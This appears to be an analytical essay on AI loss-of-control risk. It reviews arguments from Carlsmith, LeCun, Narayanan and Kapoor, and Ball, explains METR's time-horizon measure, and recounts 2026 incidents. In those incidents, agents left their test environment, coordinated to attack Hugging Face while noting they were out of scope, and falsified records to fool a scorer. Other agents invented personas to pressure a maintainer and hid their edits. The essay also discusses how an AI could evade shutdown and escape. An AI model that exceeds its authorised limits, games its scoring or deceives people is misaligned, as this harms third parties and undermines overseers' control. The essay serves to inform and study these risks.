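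### Checking and stopping a system that outperforms people

Developers can read only part of what happens inside a large network, so they may miss a dangerous goal that they could otherwise train away. They rely heavily on behaviour instead, but a capable system may behave differently when it can tell that nobody is checking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how training could make this worse. Gaining power often helps a system complete its tasks, which earns it rewards. If developers penalise only the attempts to gain power that they notice, they may end up rewarding those that are better hidden.

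Stopping a system is easy while it runs on a few known computers and its operators are paying attention. It becomes harder if the system has copied itself elsewhere or if important services depend on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add that an AI system needn't be much cleverer than a person to have an advantage, because it can run many copies of itself at once, and the copies can exchange information much faster than people can.

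Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the result would be irreversible, so developers couldn't make the technology safe in the usual way, by learning from crashes and explosions. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and those methods then have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs.

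The risk depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from earlier ones. If abilities grow slowly, developers can learn something about each generation from the one before, and a system may try to escape and fail well before another succeeds. If automated research compresses several generations into a few months, developers will have much less time to learn.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose "Scientist AI" as a safer kind of highly capable AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could help human researchers, and it could block an AI agent's proposed action if it judged the action likely to cause harm. They argue for precaution because the harm could be extreme and nobody can establish its probability.

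### LeCun on machines without instincts

Yann LeCun thinks it is a mistake to expect intelligent machines to want to survive and dominate just because people do. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people got these drives from evolution, and that intelligence alone would not give them to machines, which have no such history. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly treats stories about AI's will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.

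Carlsmith replies that the argument never relied on human instincts. It holds that power is useful for achieving objectives, so a system with a harmful objective would have a reason to seek power whatever its history. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, aims only to win games and has no fear of death. A language model is also more closely connected to evolution than LeCun's argument suggests, because it learns from text written by people who want to survive. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues think even ordinary human self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

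Carlsmith takes seriously a better version of LeCun's objection, which this reply does not answer. Evolution was not aimed at producing animals that don't seek power, but developers can try to build machines that don't, and this may not be very hard. LeCun has long argued that only a foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and his own proposed systems would choose actions subject to built-in guardrails. Writing those guardrails is difficult, however. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare it to drafting a law with no loopholes when the party looking for them may be better at finding them than the drafters.

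At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also expects progress to come gradually and in many separate fields, so that no superhuman system appears overnight. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Jet travel became very safe largely because investigators studied a long series of crashes, so the comparison works only if AI's early failures are survivable, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

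### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may eventually change the world as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades, with people remaining in control throughout.

Part of their case is that after someone invents a method, companies still have to turn it into products, and people and institutions then have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reason. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but it missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

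This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will soon run hospitals and power stations. It is weaker against claim B, because the system would first operate inside an AI company, and such companies adopt their own tools quickly. Slow adoption would still limit what an escaped system could do. If people still ran the mines, factories and power grids, a system that got rid of them would have nobody to repair its computers.

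Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are born no cleverer than their ancestors of several thousand years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. AI is part of that technology, so comparing a superhuman machine with an unaided human is misleading, since a rogue system would face people with AI of their own. But this defence requires AI that the defenders can trust. If the leading systems are all trained in similar ways, they may share a flaw, and people who can't check the rogue system may also be unable to check the one guarding against it.

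Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misaligned goals using Bostrom's imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. They argue that taking over the world would require an excellent understanding of people and circumstances. A machine that read its instructions so literally would fail at much smaller jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with larger ones. This argument works well against machines that misunderstand their instructions, but Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that understands them perfectly and has a different goal. Such a machine would have every reason to do the small jobs well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an important engineering problem. They think developers can work on it during development and use as long as abilities don't jump suddenly, so this disagreement also depends on how quickly abilities improve.

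Because nobody can say which dangers will materialise, they favour policies that build resilience by limiting damage and speeding recovery whatever goes wrong. Examples are stronger computer security, careful limits on what each AI system may access, and fail-safes that activate when it misbehaves. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a handful of organisations, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone. Resilience can't help after a catastrophe with no recovery, but it could stop many smaller failures from growing into one. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is about right could support most of these measures for that reason.

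### Existential risk as the industry's own story

Timnit Gebru suspects that talk of apocalypse helps companies gather resources and power. This view became a common theme in the press in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger published the 10% estimate. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that such talk feeds hype and serves the industry's need for investment. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that it draws attention away from data centres and AI used in war.

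The science writer Philip Ball makes the most careful version of the charge in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger both acted in good faith, but complains that journalists didn't ask how Hubinger had arrived at the number, which "seems plucked out of thin air". Alarm can also serve as marketing, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Like Bender, Ball objects that stories of agents "going rogue" shift responsibility away from the company that ran them. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on that summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents. Mitchell points out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and left a route to the internet open, and that they could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching.

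In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published that October, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Technology companies have cultivated an image of exceptional men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and they now seem to believe it themselves. The story that technical progress is unstoppable then makes the danger look like a fact of nature rather than a result of companies' choices.

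Ball is right that working at an AI company doesn't make someone's probability reliable. Carlsmith at least states the judgements behind his estimate, but they are still judgements. The claim that the industry imposed the story is less convincing. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Omohundro and Bostrom developed the argument about survival and resources before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be promoting it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks.

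Present and future harms also don't have to compete. *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) places them on one scale, from fraud and surveillance with today's models to extinction with far more capable ones. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, used to be a sceptic, and in 2019 went to an OpenAI dinner as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution over the early model GPT-2 was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but Carlini now thinks this was only because it was incompetent, and that the people worried about its successors had the better argument. Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, and how much that matters to readers will probably depend on how far they already agree with Ball.

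### Changes of view in 2026

The clearest change was in how urgently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about AI risk. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes as a warning of imminent risks. But in the essay Amodei also criticised the view that AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He wrote that people who hold this view mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that AI's behaviour is very hard to predict from first principles. By September, he was calling on companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI, and warning that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. The two positions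 are compatible, since someone can think that disaster is not inevitable but is close enough to require action.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the OpenAI break-in, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with earlier incidents. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) quotes this as a reason for aggressive regulation. A week later, Franzen was still more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

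The same events didn't change LeCun's mind. He blamed them on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test their models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also held to his long-standing view in an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He called superintelligence a science-fiction term that is harmless to discuss occasionally but "very, very harmful" once it dominates public debate.

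## How long and how hard a task current models can complete alone

Two of the arguments for claim A lead to testable predictions. If LLMs only extend patterns from their training data, they should fail at problems nobody has solved before, and if their errors accumulate, they should fail at long jobs. The models of late 2026 are a much harder test of both predictions than the models Lu and colleagues studied.

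### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long jobs is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. Until May 2026, METR based its published horizons on a set that grew to 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

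1. METR writes instructions for a task, such as training a program to sort items into classes, and a scoring program that marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Software engineers attempt the task against the clock, usually about four of them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.
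3. The model attempts each task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *p* is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). With *α* = 4, *β* = 0.8 and *t* in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes, and the chance of completing a 64-minute task is 31%. The calculation doesn't include the model's own speed, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours might finish a 27-hour task in one hour.

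By early 2026 the tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, were nearly too easy to measure the best models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would narrow that range, but they are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

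### METR's results of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

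In January, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her January guess, although the comparison is rough because METR measured it on different tasks.

The models did worse at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before its release, with a set of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

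The likely reason is that developers can reward a model for a correct program or proof within seconds, whereas it may take months to learn whether an evaluation was worth designing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, and all three consist mainly of programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

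Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last. But the weakness affects claim B as well as claim A, because designing a useful test is ordinary work for an AI researcher. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

### How much shorter the dependable horizon is

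On tasks at its 50% time horizon, a model fails half the time. A model left unsupervised needs a much higher success rate, which limits it to much shorter tasks.

The simplest assumption is that failure is equally likely in every hour of work. The chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/27), which is LeCun's error formula with hours in place of tokens. This gives an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 9 hours and a 99% chance of finishing one of about 23 minutes.

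Even this appears too generous, judging by METR's 80% figures. For GPT-5, released in 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. A constant hourly risk of failure would have given 44 minutes at 80%. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model, so it fails at some short ones and succeeds at some long ones. Its success rate therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant risk implies. The last column of the table applies the slope of GPT-5's success curve to a 27-hour horizon.

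| Success rate | Same risk in every hour | Same slope as GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Reusing the slope has some justification, because Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with one slope for all models predicted held-out results better than curves with a separate slope for each. The bottom row is still very rough, because they also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly stricter standard could therefore shorten the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes.

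Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with a projection that converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons. For 1 September 2026, the projection gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

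Part of this gap comes from the projection. METR's November measurements reached 27 hours only at 50% success, so a projection of 26.7 hours at 80% was probably too high by METR's own standard. But even the 4.9 hours in the table is about 25 times OpenAI's figure. Real requests are messier than test tasks, and Naam considers the objection that some of them may be impossible. If no one can meet 15% of requests, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, which is hard to check because Anthropic has released less data of this kind and redacted most of the important evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

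### Objections to the METR measure

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the original measurements are too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. Much of the criticism concerns the people whose times set the scale. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional networks, and there were only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with a speed bonus only for the fastest person on each task, so most people earned more by working slowly. They were also unfamiliar with the work. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than they were. If the same held for the new tasks, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

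The fairer comparison depends on the question. Someone who knows the code is the right standard for judging whether a model could replace an established engineer. But the model is new to the code, as METR's contractors were, and a system trying to break into an unfamiliar network would be in much the same position.

Witkin also objects that solutions to about a third of the tasks in the main set seem to have been public, so models may have memorised some of them, and that no model in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier" half of its tasks, meaning those METR rated as more like real work. The 30% figure is out of date, because the study dates from early 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour. But the internal figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that messiness still matters.

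METR usually replies that mismeasuring every horizon by the same factor would hardly affect the trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, even a tenfold overstatement would delay the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about a year. Witkin answers that the errors may not be uniform. If expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true horizons grow more slowly than METR's estimates.

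ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Some of METR's choices make models look less capable. For example, METR left out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some engineers fail is harder than the successful engineers' times suggest. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data.

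Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially but question what this growth means. Because tasks that take 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2, raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so its successors' gains included much of this easy range. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

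These are serious problems for anyone who wants to predict the date of superintelligence by extending the trend on METR's graph. They matter less for claim A, which depends on what models can do now. Even if the true horizon is a fifth of METR's figure, public models still complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert most of a working day. That is hard to reconcile with the view that errors must make models fail at any long task.

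### Open mathematical problems and ordinary office work

The prediction about unsolved problems has also held up poorly. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

Helping leaves room for a large human contribution, so this is weak evidence about how long a model can work without supervision.

It is better evidence against the idea that models only recombine known answers, unless people supplied all the new ideas. Nobody had solved these problems, so the training data contained no solution to copy. Bonial and colleagues could reply that GPT-6 Astra extended patterns from the proofs it was trained on. In a sense this must be true, since every proof uses earlier mathematics, but human mathematicians work from earlier proofs too. If extending patterns can help settle long-open problems, then knowing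 that a model works this way doesn't tell us which problems it can't solve.

The model's test results also count against the claim that LLMs can't pick up new skills. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. This is still in-context learning, but without the clear and explicit task description that Tayyar Madabushi thought was necessary.

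A model that scores high in one subject won't necessarily score high in another. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the math part of the Epoch Capabilities Index but scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Epoch AI tested models on office work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

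A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the criteria, and Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back if a person had submitted it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from an earlier round in October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, where a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

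In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias undermines the usual reply to LeCun, that a model can catch and repair its mistakes. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean rejects a false step even when the model judges it correct, but a model that has to judge its own research plan has no outside check to correct for this bias.

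Epoch's result also needs some qualification. By October, Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The standard is also high, and work that falls short of it can still be useful to someone willing to correct it.

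### What loss of control would also require

Bengio and colleagues' first condition for loss of control is sufficient capability, and models now have some of the capabilities required. They can complete many software jobs that take a skilled person days, help solve problems with no known answer, and learn the rules of an unfamiliar setting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of attacking flaws in software. A defender of claim A can no longer argue that models are generally unable to do long or original work.

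To stay beyond human control, however, a system would have to keep running after its developer tried to stop it. A leading model needs many specialised chips, so it couldn't run on an ordinary laptop. It would have to copy its weights to another data centre and buy or steal computing time there without the owners noticing. When they did notice, it would have to move again. A time horizon doesn't measure the ability to do any of this, because the tester provides the computers and nobody tries to shut the model down during the task.

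METR's original tasks differed from a struggle with people in other ways, which Witkin quotes from METR's own paper. They involved no competing agents, the surroundings rarely changed unless the model changed them, and few tasks punished a single mistake. A model trying to deceive a security team would face opponents who act on their own, and a single mistake could expose it. Feedback would also be slow and unclear, because the team may not reveal that it has become suspicious, and models still show poor judgement in such situations.

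Unreliability offers only limited protection, however. Lewis observes that for some achievements, such as a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero can be transformative. The same could be true of an escape. Suppose an escape required 160 hours of skilled work, about a month. With a 27-hour horizon and the same risk of failure in every hour, a single attempt would succeed about 1.6% of the time. If a hundred copies tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 81%. But if the developer noticed the first failed attempt and shut down the other copies, the chance would stay close to 1.6%.

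METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes plans to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and to study how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world. Without such measures, the case that a current model couldn't survive on its own rests mostly on the practical difficulties it would face. Those are considerable, but a model's failure in a realistic test would be stronger evidence for claim A.

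## What AI agents did outside their test environments in 2026

OpenAI came close to running such a test by accident in July 2026, when agents it was evaluating escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts of the incident are OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research based on six days of work at OpenAI.

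### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at attacking software. In each task, an agent receives a flawed program and must exploit one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Agents were told that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

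Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways around them. All the agents could install software from a shared internal store, and on 8 July one discovered that it could leave notes there for others. Its first note asked for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

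By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes, and agreed on ways to veto one another's riskier plans. One agent with a large budget took over the founder's notes and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

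On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects the next day to join the attack, and about 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several connected systems. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production servers. They also took credentials, private data and four private code repositories. They altered one repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

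Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model used material left behind by the earlier ones to gain administrator access to OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alarm. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July.

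### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of the first note, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check this, so the agents could have cheated their way to full marks by submitting the flag, without the attack.

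The agents spent most of their joint effort trying to fool a check they imagined, which led to the attack. They hoped to find material on Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
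| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions, describing the attack as an attempt to find or steal the answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get credit for the tasks OpenAI had given them.

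Many of the agents also recorded in their reasoning that they were exceeding their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, although the agents would have sent the email from a computer they had hacked. METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' work and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

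The agents also developed ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain small tests of these methods. The methods targeted the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people. That finding is less certain than the others because three people had far too much material to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

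OpenAI traced some of this conduct to training. That conduct is another example of goal misspecification, this time in a far more capable system. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and was rewarded. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

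### Incidents at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not escape. AISI ran a computer-security challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

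In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alarm, but the behavior had begun three days earlier.

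Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder conduct. Claude models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

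Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed in July and September. In those incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

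### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack. In Khlaaf's view, headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* wrongly focus on the model. Attributing autonomy or intent to the models, Khlaaf argues, helps the company by excusing it and making its products seem unstoppable.

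Eryk Salvaggio makes the same case in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests). OpenAI removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks, left a route to the internet open and failed to monitor what followed, so Salvaggio prefers to call the models "off leash". Salvaggio also points out that the 1,200 agents were not independent, since nearly all of them were copies of one model. Their agreement to attack is closer to one decision repeated many times than to 1,200 separate decisions. That makes the number of agents less impressive, but it also means that a single bad tendency can appear in hundreds of them at once.

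Much in OpenAI's own account supports the critics. In late May, an internal team saw agents passing notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and those on call said there was no need to stop it. After the software store crashed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were passing notes again the next day.

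METR's investigators focused more on what the agents did once they had the opportunity. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. The opportunity explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they broke in when their instructions allowed only one method and they had acknowledged that limit in their reasoning.

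Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "rogue". If it means acting outside what the operators authorised, the agents clearly went rogue. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the narrower term "rogue deployment" for agents that run autonomously without human knowledge. That term fits only loosely, because OpenAI launched these agents and knew they were running, though it didn't know what they were doing. Anthropic uses "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. The evidence for this is the weakest of the three, because the agents were trying to get a passing score.

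Khlaaf and Salvaggio are persuasive about who should answer for the attack, but that question can be settled without knowing how readily these models break limits when a barrier fails. A person who lets a dangerous dog off its leash is responsible for the bite, even though another dog might not have bitten anyone.

### Evidence that could separate the two readings

If poor engineering explains the agents' behavior, that behavior should largely disappear once the tasks are solvable and the limits are clear. If training has given the models a tendency to pursue tasks past the limits set for them, similar behavior should keep appearing in other settings.

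Impossible tasks were clearly part of the reason agents went out of bounds. Only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks have never been solved, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But impossibility can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went out of bounds.

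Clearer limits also help. OpenAI found in early tests that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that its customers' models have. This is the best evidence for the engineering reading, and it suggests that simple precautions would have prevented most of the attacks. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to find the credentials and post them for the rest. With so few agents to work together, though, the attack might never have got going.

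In the most direct test, Anthropic reran parts of its earlier incidents with altered evidence and concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Its researchers restarted the model partway through an incident and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise it as real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to a test environment that had accidentally misled the models. Anthropic had given a similar explanation in July, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but withdrew it in September.

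Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

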